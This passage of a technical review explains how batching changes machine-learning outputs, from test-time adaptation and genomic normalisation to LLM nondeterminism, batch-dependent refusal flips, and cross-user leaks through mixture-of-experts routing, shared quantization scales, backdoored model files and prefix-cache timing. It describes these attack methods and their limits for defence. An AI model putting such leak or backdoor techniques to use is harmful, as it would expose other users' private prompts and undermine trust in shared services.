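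The attack succeeded for 67–97% of triggered images, depending on the image collection, the adaptation method and the trigger. On CIFAR-10-C, the overall distribution of labels stayed close to what it was without an attack, with a divergence of 0.006, compared with more than 0.03 for an earlier attack. However, the classifier became noticeably less consistent in how it labelled an image and a slightly edited copy of it, so an operator who checked for this might still notice a problem.

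In these tests the attacker supplied half of every batch, which is a lot for a busy public service. The average success rate fell to about 60% when the attacker's share varied evenly between 10% and 50%, and it fell to about 38% when the share was mostly near 10%.

MedBN gave little protection here, leaving success rates of 72–84% on CIFAR-10-C. Nguyen and Nguyen explain that the median mainly makes it hard to compute how a malicious image should change. An attacker can do that computation on the original network, which uses the mean, and the result still works against the median. But the attacker controlled half the batch in this test, the point at which Park and colleagues' proof stops applying. The test doesn't show how well MedBN would resist the same attack if the attacker controlled only 5% or 10% of the batch.

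All these experiments used public image collections, and they concern services that adapt to images from different users together. If an operator adapts separately for each customer, or not at all, one customer's uploads can't affect another's results in this way.

### Patients normalised together

Medical researchers found the same dependence without any attacker. A gene-expression signature is a rule that uses the activity of a set of genes to predict, for instance, how long a patient will survive or how well a treatment will work. Measurements differ between laboratories and machines, so researchers normalise them before applying the rule. Leek (2015), in *A surprisingly tricky issue when using genomic signatures for personalized medicine*, gives the example of subtracting each gene's mean across the patients in the test set. Batch normalisation begins with the same subtraction, using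 the mean across images instead of patients.

Patil, Bachant-Winner and colleagues (2014), in *Avoiding test set bias with rank-based prediction*, use the term test-set bias when the prediction for one patient depends on the data of the other patients in the test set. They studied PAM50, a 50-gene signature that assigns a breast tumour to whichever of five subtypes has the most similar average profile. They normalised the data from 198 patients together and recorded each patient's subtype, then repeated the analysis with the same patients in random groups of 2 to 120. Some patients' subtypes changed, especially in small groups.

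The subtypes patients were assigned also depended on the mix of patients in the group. Breast tumours with receptors for the hormone oestrogen are called ER-positive, and those without are called ER-negative. In groups of 40, the subtypes agreed best with the original ones when about a third of the patients were ER-negative, as in the full set of 198. With other proportions, they often differed.

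Zhao, Rødland and colleagues (2015), in *Molecular subtyping for clinically defined breast cancer subgroups*, measured how often a tumour's assigned subtype changes with the group it is analysed in. From 118 tumours, of which 46% were ER-positive, they formed a group of 75 in which only 15% were. When they centred the genes within this group, 25 of the 75 tumours (33.3%) got a different subtype from their original one. The subtypes were wrong for 28% of tumours in a group with only ER-positive tumours and for 41% in a group with only ER-negative tumours.

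The gene *ESR1*, which encodes the oestrogen receptor, illustrates the cause. Its median value was 1.68 in the patients whose data researchers used to build PAM50, and 3.34 in a Norwegian study of only ER-positive patients. For a patient in that study with a value of 2.5, subtracting the study's own median gives −0.84, as if the gene were unusually inactive. But among the ER-positive patients in the original group, 1.68 was the 20th percentile. The 20th percentile in the Norwegian study was 1.3, and subtracting that instead gives +1.2.

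In the most extreme test, Zhao and colleagues normalised groups in which all tumours had the same known subtype. PAM50 then identified only 17–33% of them correctly, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing among five subtypes.

### Predictors that need only one patient

Zhao and colleagues proposed subtracting the percentile that suits the kind of patients in a study, as in the *ESR1* example. In their group of 75, this reduced the number of wrong subtypes from 25 to 4. The method corrects for a known imbalance, but each patient's result still depends on the other patients in the study, because the 20th percentile is calculated from their data.

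Another option is to normalise each new patient against a fixed reference set, much as a conventional image classifier uses fixed statistics from training. The patient's result then does not depend on who else is tested. Patil and colleagues point out that this requires many representative samples from the same type of measuring device, which exist for only some devices.

A single-sample predictor needs no reference set because it compares genes within one patient. Suppose the test is whether gene A is more active than gene B, and a patient's values are 8 and 6. The answer is yes, whatever group the patient is in. If we first centre each gene by subtracting its group average, the answer depends on the group. In a group where A averages 9 and B averages 5, the patient's values become −1 and +1, so the answer is no. In a group where both average 7, they become +1 and −1, so the answer is yes.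 Patil and colleagues built a replacement for PAM50 from five such pairs of genes. In an evaluation on 6,297 patients from 28 datasets, they found its predictions comparable to PAM50's.

It is less clear whether one can leave the normalisation out of an existing signature. PAM50 compares the ranks of genes rather than their exact values, and Patil (2016), in *Assessing reproducibility and value in genomic signatures*, found that the subtypes it assigned without normalisation no longer changed with the group. He also trained a similar model to distinguish mild (grade 1) from severe (grade 3) tumours. On one type of device, it recognised 92% of grade 1 tumours with or without normalisation, and 67% of grade 3 tumours with normalisation and 65% without.

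Zhao and colleagues, however, found that PAM50 made the most errors when they did no centring. This is probably because researchers computed PAM50's subtype profiles from centred data, so uncentred measurements don't match them. Using ranks does not solve this, because centring subtracts a different amount from each gene and can change which of a patient's genes rank highest, as in the example of A and B. A patient's assigned subtype may therefore be the same in every group and still be wrong. A predictor built from the start on within-patient comparisons does not have this mismatch.

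More recent software checks the group before choosing methods. *BreastSubtypeR* (Yang, Hartman and Sifakis, 2025) presents a package that avoids the standard centring methods if at most 39% or at least 69% of the patients are ER-positive. The package always includes the single-sample predictors. In simulated groups with about 10% ER-positive patients, the methods it selected agreed with the reference subtypes in 89.9% of cases on average, compared with 70.9% for those it excluded. With about 90% ER-positive patients, the figures were 84.2% and 66.4%.

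The package is meant for research, and clinics can use standardised commercial tests such as Prosigna, so these error rates do not measure how often patients in ordinary care get the wrong subtype. Single-sample predictors classify each patient independently of the others, but some perform less well on older measuring devices than on RNA sequencing.

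## The same prompt answered differently when the server is busy

A user who sends a language model the same prompt twice at temperature zero can get two different answers, because the number of requests the server processes in a batch affects how it rounds. In exact arithmetic, the other requests would not affect the answer, because the model's normalisation layers use only numbers from the request itself. Test-time normalisation, by contrast, makes an image's label depend on its batch by design.

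### How the order of addition changes a word

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, shows the consequence with two sums that should be equal:

(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0

0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

In the first sum, the computer has too few digits to store 0.1 alongside 10^20, so the 0.1 disappears. In the second, the large numbers cancel before the computer adds the 0.1.

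The same thing happens on a smaller scale when a computer splits up a long sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 each time and ends with 1,000. If it adds the first two and the last two separately, it gets 1,000 and 8, then rounds their total of 1,008 to 1,010.

Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have many cores working in parallel. A kernel is a small GPU program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. When the batch is large, the kernel can give each core whole sums to compute. Doing this with a small batch would leave some cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial totals. With the numbers above, a three-digit machine would return 1,000 on a busy server and 1,010 on a quiet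 one.

Real rounding errors are far smaller, and most don't change what the user sees. The model's calculation ends with a score, called a logit, for every token, and at temperature zero the software picks the token with the highest logit. Rounding can change that choice only if the two highest logits are almost equal.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how close the two highest logits have to be for batching to change the top-ranked token. They ran a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on the same texts alone and in batches of 32, and compared the top-ranked token at 32,640 positions. Batching changed it at 62 of them (0.19%). At all 62, the two highest logits had been less than 0.05 apart, which was true of only 4.3% of positions. Running the texts alone a second time changed nothing, so the differences came from batching, not from variation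 between runs.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows one such near-tie. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run with the same question, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so the software picked "have".

Once one token changes, the model computes every later token from a different text, so the two answers can end up very different. Longer answers have more chances to reach a near-tie between candidate tokens. If each token independently had a 0.2% chance of changing, an answer of *n* tokens would contain a change with probability 1 − 0.998^n, which is about 10% for 50 tokens and 45% for 300.

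### A thousand answers to one prompt

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 a thousand times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The lab got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", which is also correct. When the lab switched to kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

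Thinking Machines Lab points out that repeating a matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical results every time, even on a GPU. Many engineers had blamed this kind of variation on the GPU's cores finishing in an unpredictable order, but the kernels that a language model uses to generate text don't normally let that order affect a sum. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would therefore return the same answers.

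Users control only their own request, but the batch size changes with the load on the server. The lab expects the same problem on ordinary processors and on Google's TPU chips, because it comes from how programmers write kernels, not from GPUs themselves.

A batch-invariant kernel avoids the problem because it computes bit-for-bit the same result for a request whatever the size and content of the server batch. Kernels can also have this property by accident. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, with texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap between the two highest logits at about 54% of positions, but batches of 32 changed it nowhere. With texts of 512 tokens, no batch size they tried had any effect. Someone who tested only at that length would wrongly conclude that the model was unaffected.

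### The number of other requests, or what they contain

In a matrix multiplication, each request has its own rows of numbers, and the sums for one request never include numbers from another. A larger batch changes only how the kernel splits those sums. An answer can therefore depend on how many people are using a service without reflecting the content of their prompts. The length of those prompts may still matter, because it can affect how the server divides its work.

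A request's position in the batch usually makes no difference either. Thinking Machines Lab says that most matrix-multiplication software gives the same result in every position. It names one exception, stream-k, a method that splits the sums differently in different parts of the output.

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested whether the content of other requests affects a model's refusals. The test kept the batch size at eight and varied which other prompts were sent at the same time. It found no overall effect, but it could reliably detect only a change of 4.7 percentage points or more, and Kadadekar could confirm that the prompts had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases. Of the 31 changes that did occur, 28 were in the unsafe direction. That is too few changes to show that other users' prompts weaken refusals,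 but the imbalance is a reason to repeat the test with better records of which prompts shared a batch.

Ordinary rounding can change an answer without any information passing between users. Faults and attacks that do pass information between users work through other parts of the server, and the next section covers them.

### Refusals that change with the batch size

A changed word matters more if it turns a refusal into compliance. A model that is nearly undecided about a harmful request might refuse it when the server is quiet and answer it when the server is busy. Safety testers often send prompts one at a time, so they could miss the change.

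Kadadekar first compared answers from three small models (1 to 3 billion parameters) at temperature zero and batch sizes from 1 to 32. Some prompts tested safety, for instance with harmful requests or questions that invite a biased answer. Others tested knowledge and reasoning, to show how often batching changes answers in general. Scoring software labelled every answer. The label changed for 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of the others, which suggested that batching affected safety more.

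Most of the apparent changes were scoring errors. Kadadekar reports that a manual check of 63 of them found only 17 real changes in behaviour. In many of the rest, the model had just worded its refusal differently. The corrected rate is about 0.16%, though it relies on one reviewer's judgement. This is close to the 0.14% for ordinary questions, so much of the apparent difference may have come from the scoring software.

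A larger comparison of 15 models supports this. Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as other labels, so there was no sign of a general bias against safety. Changes from compliance to refusal were about twice as common as the reverse (159 against 81). The share of safety labels that changed ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models. The share of a model's texts that changed at all predicted this rate, with a correlation of 0.91, but its type of safety training didn't.

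In the last experiment, Kadadekar tested the cause by rerunning 55 prompts whose labels had changed before, using vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. Twenty-two labels changed with standard kernels, and no labels or texts changed with vLLM's batch-invariant setting. Because Kadadekar chose prompts that had already changed, 22 out of 55 is not an estimate of how often refusals change. But the result is good evidence that the order of addition caused the changes on this hardware and software. All three models in this experiment were small, so the rates may not apply to the much larger ones behind commercial chatbots.

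### Test scores that move between runs

Researchers often judge a new method by a difference of one or two points on a benchmark, so they need to know how much a score varies when nothing has changed. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied systems in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a new version if it scores better. Each run began by scoring the same one-sentence instruction on the same 600 questions, which gave them many repeats of a measurement that should have been identical every time.

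On GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, up to 9.8% of answers changed between right and wrong from one run to another. On two tasks that ask only for a category label, at most 1.5% did. Hu and Tang explain that long answers are the most sensitive to the batch. They allowed up to 320 tokens for a maths solution and 48 for a label.

Many of the changes cancelled out, and the overall GSM8K score ranged from 61.0% to 64.3%. That 3.3-point range is still larger than the best average gain on GSM8K from any selection rule in Hu and Tang's main study, which was 3.1 points. A researcher who ran the old and new instructions once each could easily mistake this variation for an improvement. Hu and Tang avoided the problem by repeating the runs, and their conclusions held when they rescored the instructions three times.

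Yuan and colleagues found larger swings in reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens before they answer. They ran each benchmark on 12 set-ups, covering every combination of two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups, or nearly three problems. The length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. These figures don't separate the effect of batch size from that of hardware.

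The swings depended heavily on the number format. Most models run in BF16, which stores the significant part of a number in 7 binary digits, compared with 10 in FP16 and 23 in FP32. The table combines the results of Yuan and colleagues with a separate test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, who compared the formats on a single GPU.

| Format | Binary digits | Top tokens changed by batching, of 32,640 (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | Standard deviation of AIME'24 accuracy (7B reasoning model) |
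|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | 320 | 9.15 points |
| FP16 | 10 | 45 | 5.74 points |
| FP32 | 23 | 0 | 0 |

FP16 stores three more binary digits than BF16, so its rounding steps are 2^3 = 8 times finer. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the changes in the gap between the two highest logits were also about 8 times smaller with FP16.

### A fault that appeared only at certain batch sizes

Rounding can swap two tokens that the model scores almost equally. A software fault tied to batch size can cause worse errors. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described such a fault in the servers that run its Claude models.

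Before the software picks a token, it makes a shortlist of the most probable ones. On TPU chips, Anthropic used a fast approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only about improbable tokens. Because of a compiler bug, the method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. It could drop the most probable token from the list, even when that token was far more probable than any other.

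A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug. Engineers removed the workaround in late August 2025, when they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it might also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The company withdrew the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September.

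The fault was hard to find because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Whether it appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's usual evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Two unrelated faults were degrading answers in the same weeks, which made the reports even harder to interpret.

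Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of efficiency. It also said that it never lowers the quality of its models because of demand or server load. That statement is compatible with what happened, because nobody intended the answers to depend on batch size.

Ordinary rounding differences make such faults harder to spot, because if the same prompt regularly gives different texts, one more difference doesn't look suspicious. On a batch-invariant server, any difference between two runs of the same prompt at temperature zero would mean something was wrong.

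### Remedies

Batch-invariant kernels split each sum the same way no matter how many requests there are. In attention, where a model combines information from earlier tokens, they do this by fixing the size of the pieces instead of their number. A conventional kernel might divide a sum over 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 because four cores are free. A batch-invariant kernel with a fixed piece size of 256 always makes three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

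Batch-invariant computation is slower because it leaves some cores idle when the batch is small. Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 short answers from an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and another with a better attention kernel took 42, about 1.6 times as long as standard vLLM. The lab had made little effort to optimise either batch-invariant version.

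Operators no longer have to write such kernels themselves. vLLM has the setting that Kadadekar tested, and LMSYS used the lab's work to build a deterministic mode for SGLang, another serving program. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty say the batch-invariant approach causes roughly a twofold slowdown.

Another method, MarginGate, needs less computation. It generates text with the fast kernels and recomputes a step in a fixed way only if the two highest logits are close. On Llama-3.1-8B, it made the answers reproducible by recomputing 18.56% of steps.

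Running the model in FP32 makes near-ties much less likely to flip, but takes about twice the memory and computation of a 16-bit format. Yuan and colleagues reduce the memory needed with a method called LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and does the calculations in 32. Higher precision does not guarantee that the dependence disappears. On MATH500, a larger set of maths problems, the 7B reasoning model's accuracy still had a standard deviation of 0.12 points in FP32.

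Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to change the model instead of the server. They fine-tuned it, meaning that they trained it further, with a penalty for near-ties:

L = L_CE + λ max(0, m − (ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)).

L_CE is the usual training loss, which rewards the model for predicting the right token. ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the two highest logits. The penalty applies only if the gap between them is smaller than the margin m, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The margin is twice the 99.9th percentile of the measured changes in the gap caused by batching.

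On GSM8K, the share of answers that differed between a batch of 1 and a batch of 32 fell from 53.8% with ordinary fine-tuning to 38.1% with the penalty. Accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. The penalty did not help on programming problems. It made near-ties rarer, but those that remained flipped as easily as before, so the method can't guarantee identical answers. It adds no computation when the model is in use, but it adds little to a method like MarginGate, which would still need the same threshold for what counts as close and would recheck steps only slightly less often. The experiments covered only models of up to half a billion parameters, and it is unclear whether larger ones would benefit.

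### Is determinism worth paying for?

Most users would not notice if a chatbot wrote "Queens, New York" one day and "New York City" the next, but a slowdown of 60% or more would force an operator to buy more hardware or charge higher prices. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) argues that operators should first decide whether the average score, the result of each task or the exact text has to stay the same. Full determinism is required only if the exact text has to stay the same.

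Changes in text often have little effect on the average result. Verma tested this for prefix caching, which saves time by reusing earlier calculations when prompts begin with the same words. Prefix caching can also change the text at temperature zero. Switching it on changed 34–47% of answers to GSM8K questions in three models, but average accuracy moved by less than one percentage point. Verma did not run the same test for batch size, but Hu and Tang's results suggest that its effect on individual questions can be larger, at least for a small model on a busy server.

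Determinism makes an answer repeatable but not necessarily correct. If a model is almost evenly split between two verdicts, a batch-invariant server will always return the same one, but the choice will be just as arbitrary. The answer is also only guaranteed to repeat while the software stays the same. When Verma replaced one attention kernel with another, 39–55% of texts changed.

For benchmark scores, repeated runs can be a better use of money than a single deterministic run, because they show how uncertain the score is. Yuan and colleagues recommend that researchers who can afford it sample several answers at a temperature above zero and report the average with error bars.

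Processing requests without batching would be a much more expensive way to get repeatable answers than using batch-invariant kernels, which keep most of the savings from batching. Verma estimated that a million output tokens from an 8-billion-parameter model cost $7.96 in GPU time when the server handled one request at a time and $0.063 when it batched them continuously, a 127-fold difference.

Some users need exact repeatability enough to accept its drawbacks. In reinforcement learning, one program generates answers and another uses them to adjust the model's weights, and small numerical differences between the two can disrupt training. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, training collapsed partway through when the two programs' calculations differed and nothing corrected for it, but went smoothly when they matched exactly. A standard statistical correction also prevented the collapse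 without an exact match.

Stable averages also don't help someone whose own result changes. In Verma's caching test, 1.1–2.0% of answers went from right to wrong, and a similar share went from wrong to right. If the cases were job applications, the employer would see the same overall acceptance rate, but some applicants would be rejected because of a server setting. An applicant who appealed might get a different decision if the application were rerun at a quieter hour, and the employer couldn't tell whether the first decision had been a mistake or a near-tie. An operator could run such decisions on a separate batch-invariant server and leave ordinary conversation on the faster one.

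## Requests from strangers computed together: leaks and interference

Some ways of saving memory or computation make the result for one request depend on the content of others, which ordinary rounding does not. A stranger's text can then change the answer a user gets, which is interference. The text can also leak, because the user can learn something about it by studying how their answers vary.

Most of the evidence comes from laboratory tests that gave the attacker unusual advantages. The main exception is prompt caching, where researchers found leaks in commercial services.

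### Experts with limited room

Many large language models are mixture-of-experts models. Some of their layers contain several alternative subnetworks, called experts, and a component called the router sends each token to only a few of them. The open model Mixtral-8×7B has 46.7 billion weights but uses only 12.9 billion for each token (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024, *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*).

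If most tokens in a batch go to the same expert, the hardware reserved for the other experts is wasted. Developers therefore often limit how many tokens an expert can process per batch. For B requests of T tokens each, with n experts and k experts per token, the limit is

capacity = C × kBT/n,

rounded to a whole number. At C = 1, there is just enough room if the tokens spread evenly. Once an expert is full, the software either sends further tokens to another expert or skips this step for them.

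Suppose an expert has room for two tokens, and Ann's request comes before Ben's in the batch. If one of Ann's tokens goes to the expert, Ben's first token gets the other place. If two do, the model has to compute Ben's answer without that expert. Ordinary traffic can cause this interference. Requests at the front of the batch get the first places, so a request's position can also affect its answer.

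Hayes and colleagues caused such an overflow on purpose. They targeted the prompt "Solve the following equation: 1+1=", to which Mixtral's most probable answer was "2". They filled the other seven places in the batch with random tokens and repeatedly changed some of them, keeping changes that made "2" less likely. After about 60 rounds, the attacker's tokens filled one expert completely, the target prompt lost its place there, and the most probable answer became "1". The same seven requests also caused an error on one of two similar sums.

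Hayes and colleagues call this a toy experiment. The attacker controlled the whole batch except the target and put the target last. The attack failed when the target came first. Mixtral has no capacity limit by default, so they had to add one. They set it at 38 of the batch's 96 tokens, which they say would almost certainly make answers to longer prompts worse. The attack failed with a limit of 48 or more.

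Removing the limit prevents this interference entirely but makes the system somewhat less efficient. Hayes and colleagues found that their attack also failed when they put the requests in random order or chose experts partly at random, but these measures don't guarantee protection.

### Ties that reveal a prompt

In the design that Hayes and colleagues tested, the router picks the best experts for each token. In expert-choice routing, the software fills each expert's fixed number of places with the tokens in the batch that score highest for that expert. Every expert then has the same amount of work, but each token competes for places with all the others in the batch, including those of other users.

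*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) showed that this competition can reveal a prompt. Suppose an expert has one place left, and the next token of a victim's prompt competes for it with an attacker's guess at that token. If the guess is wrong, the two tokens have different scores and the higher one gets the place, whatever their order in the batch. If the guess is right and the text before it also matches, the scores are equal, and the software gives the place to whichever token comes first. The attacker can therefore test the guess by running the batch twice with the two requests in opposite orders. If the guess is right, the attacker's own output changes.

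The attack recovered 996 of 1,000 secret messages, but under very favourable conditions:

- Each message was a single common English word, and the attacker guessed only among 27 characters.
- The model consisted of Mixtral's first two layers, changed to use expert-choice routing, with scores rounded to make ties more likely.
- The attacker had a copy of the model, decided where each request stood in the batch, and could have the victim's message processed again with every guess.

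The attacker also has to work out which experts each token passed through. With 8 experts per layer, a token has 2^16 (about 65,000) possible routes through two layers and 2^80 (about 10^24) through ten. Yona and colleagues conclude that the attack is currently infeasible against real systems, though they expect better methods to make it more efficient. The most reliable defence is to stop tokens from different users competing for the same places. Randomness in the batch order or the experts' capacity would also disrupt the attack, which needs precise control over both.

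Mixture-of-experts models are still common. The examples in *Online Quantization*, a current page of documentation for the serving program vLLM, include Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b. Such a model is vulnerable to overflow only if it has a capacity limit that a batch can reach, and to the tie attack only if it uses expert-choice routing across users. Anyone can check an open model's routing code, but developers of closed models often don't publish theirs, so customers can't tell whether either problem applies.

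### One rounding scale for the whole batch

Quantization saves memory and time by storing numbers less precisely, for example as one of 256 levels instead of in a 16-bit format. The software has to decide how far apart the levels are. For 8-bit integers (INT8), Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Leak Your Data Across the Batch*, give the spacing as

α = (max − min)/255,

where max and min are the largest and smallest activations. Each activation is then rounded to the nearest level. With dynamic quantization, the software works out α while the model is running. If it uses one scale for everything it processes together (per-tensor quantization), max and min may come from other users' requests.

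For example, suppose one user's activations run from 0 to 2.55, and one of them is 0.30. The table shows what happens to the 0.30 when that user's request is computed with different users' requests, assuming no activation is below 0.

| Largest activation in the batch | α | 0.30 is stored as |
|---|---|---|
| 2.55 (the user's own) | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| 17.85 (from neighbour A) | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| 20.40 (from neighbour B) | 0.08 | 0.32 |

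When a quantized layer uses one scale for the whole batch, a request with large activations makes everyone else's numbers coarser. Different requests can change the scale by different amounts, so a user's results contain a trace of who else was in the batch. Two different neighbours are unlikely to have the same effect in every quantized layer. Batch-invariant kernels would not remove this dependence, because they fix only the order of addition, and the scale would still depend on other people's data.

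Foerster and colleagues call the leak Quantamination. The attacker's request runs alongside the victim's, and the attacker records the log probability of each token in their own answer (the logarithm of the probability that the model gave the token, which some services report). The attacker then runs the same model privately, trying one candidate after another in the victim's place, starting with the most likely words, until the log probability matches the recorded one to within a millionth.

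The attack recovered 99.6–100% of the victim's tokens in sequences of up to 20 tokens. The batch contained only the attacker's and the victim's requests, and the attacker knew which model was in use. The models had only 1 million to 135 million parameters, so the result doesn't show how well the attack would work on a commercial chatbot.

The accuracy figures also leave out runs that took more than four hours. A model trained on children's stories completed all 100 runs when the secret was a similar story, but only 12 when it was text from Wikipedia and 8 when it was news. The two general-purpose models completed 96 and 88 of 100 runs on Wikipedia text. They needed about 1,000 to 1,300 guesses per token, compared with about 25,000 for random guessing.

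The attack was much weaker when the attacker didn't have a collection that included the secret. In tests with images of handwritten digits, the attack almost always identified the victim's image when it was in the attacker's collection. When it wasn't, the attack named the right digit only 10–16% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

Real services are also noisier than a laboratory. Foerster and colleagues sent the prompt "Hello my name is" 20 times at temperature zero through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many AI providers, and the log probabilities varied between runs. An attack that looks for differences of a millionth would probably fail with this much variation, although a more sophisticated attack might allow for it.

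Widely used software still includes the vulnerable settings. Foerster and colleagues report that vLLM's online mode for FP8 (an 8-bit floating-point format) and the dynamic quantization functions of ONNX Runtime and PyTorch use one shared scale by default. SGLang offers a shared scale as an option. The INT8 modes of vLLM, SGLang and DeepSpeed use a separate scale for each token, so they do not leak in this way.

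The current vLLM documentation partly qualifies that list. vLLM still offers per-tensor FP8, but on some GPUs, including Nvidia's Ada and Hopper generations, it gives each token its own scale for the activations in linear layers "for better performance". Two operators with the same setting may therefore have different exposure if their hardware differs.

In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) used an automated tool to check 1,680 public model files in the ONNX format. They found that dynamic quantization caused an unintended leak of information between requests in 269 of them, though they say it may be difficult to exploit.

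Computing a separate scale for each token prevents the leak. In the example above, α would stay at 0.01 and 0.30 at 0.30, regardless of the neighbour. Foerster and colleagues say that this is also more accurate, because one extreme value no longer affects every token, and that it can be faster on modern GPUs. Operators therefore have little reason to keep the shared scale. Fixing the scale in advance from sample data also prevents the leak but adapts less well to unusual inputs.

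### Models built to leak

Küchler and colleagues also studied backdoors that deliberately leak data between users. A backdoor is a hidden change to a model that has no effect until an input contains a secret trigger. Here, the attacker adds a few operations to the model file. When a request in the batch contains the trigger, these operations copy data from one user's place in the batch to another's.

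The backdoor can send the attacker's output to the victim, or the victim's output to the attacker. Küchler and colleagues did not measure success rates for these two attacks, because copying always works once the trigger is present. Copying the victim's output doesn't give the attacker the victim's prompt, since the model has already processed the prompt by the time the backdoor becomes active. Another version of the backdoor can obtain the prompt by steering the model's calculations so that the model repeats the prompt in its output.

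Steering is less certain than copying. Küchler and colleagues tested steering on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and tried several layers in each. The table gives the success rate with the best layer and how often the unmodified model produced the same kind of output.

| Aim of the steering | With the backdoor | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the user's prompt | 88–100% | 5–8% |
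| Refuse the request | 100% | 0–29% |
| Threaten to report the user to a security team | 99–100% | 0–2% |

An attacker could choose the best layer in the same way, so these rates are relevant to a real attack. Getting an altered model onto somebody else's server is harder, and code review makes this difficult at a large AI company. Küchler and colleagues are more worried about third parties who convert popular models to other formats and upload them to public collections. Even then, an attacker normally can't choose who shares their batch, so they could spy on whoever was in it but would struggle to target a particular person.

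Operators can protect themselves by using only models from trusted sources and checking each file before use. The tool that found the 269 leaking files can also prove that a model keeps requests separate, though it doesn't yet support every model.

### Response times that reveal a prompt

Prefix caching reuses calculations between prompts that begin the same way. This works because an ordinary chatbot's calculations for each token depend only on that token and those before it. The second prompt may arrive well after the first, so the two requests don't have to be in the same server batch.

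vLLM stores the calculations in blocks of a fixed number of tokens and reuses only complete blocks. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* gives an example with blocks of four tokens. If two prompts share their first ten tokens, the second can reuse two blocks, or eight tokens, and the server has to compute the rest.

The stored calculations come from identical text, so another person's prompt does not affect the meaning of the answer, but it does make the first word appear sooner. Suppose a clinic uses a standard form that begins with a patient's name and diagnosis. If someone submits the form with guessed details and the server responds unusually fast, a clinic employee may recently have sent the same details.

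*Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM's Chunk-Based Prefix Caching*, a May 2025 entry in the GitHub Advisory Database, reports how clearly response times revealed a match between prompts on one local machine. The AUC, which is 0.5 for pure guessing and 1 for perfect detection, was 0.571 when the prompts shared one token and 0.99 when they shared eight. The advisory rates the vulnerability's severity as low and lists vLLM 0.9.0 as the fixed version.

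An attacker might try to recover a whole prompt by guessing one token at a time. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested such an attack, called PromptPeek, in a simulated service. PromptPeek uses the order in which requests finish, rather than direct timing, because SGLang can serve requests with the longest cached beginnings first. On a 13-billion-parameter model, it succeeded in 95% of cases without background knowledge. When the attacker knew the template, it recovered all or part of the user's input in 99% of cases. For one template, 60 requests were enough to reveal a person's gender, age, weight and height.

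Commercial services are harder to attack. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) timed the responses of 17 providers in September and October 2024. They found that seven shared caches between all users of at least one model. They could tell whether someone had sent a particular long prompt, but they couldn't recover unknown prompts in practice, partly because one wrong token makes every later guess useless. An attacker also can't repeat a measurement to make it more reliable, because the first attempt puts the guess in the cache.

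Gu and colleagues raise similar doubts about an earlier demonstration, *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024). That attack recovered prompts in a local simulation without network delays, cleared the cache between attempts, and needed more than 200 measurements per token on average. Gu and colleagues think such attacks are unlikely to threaten real services at present, but note that a prompt would be easier to recover if it followed a known template with only a few private fields.

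It is hard to say in general how strong the signal is. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) finds that it depends on the length of the shared text, the size of the model, the load on the server and the hardware. Gu and colleagues also found that length matters at three real providers, where detection was fairly reliable for prompts of about 1,000 tokens or more and fell to chance as prompts became very short. But they found no clear effect of model size at the one provider where they compared models of different sizes.

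### Separate caches, and how a gateway can rejoin them

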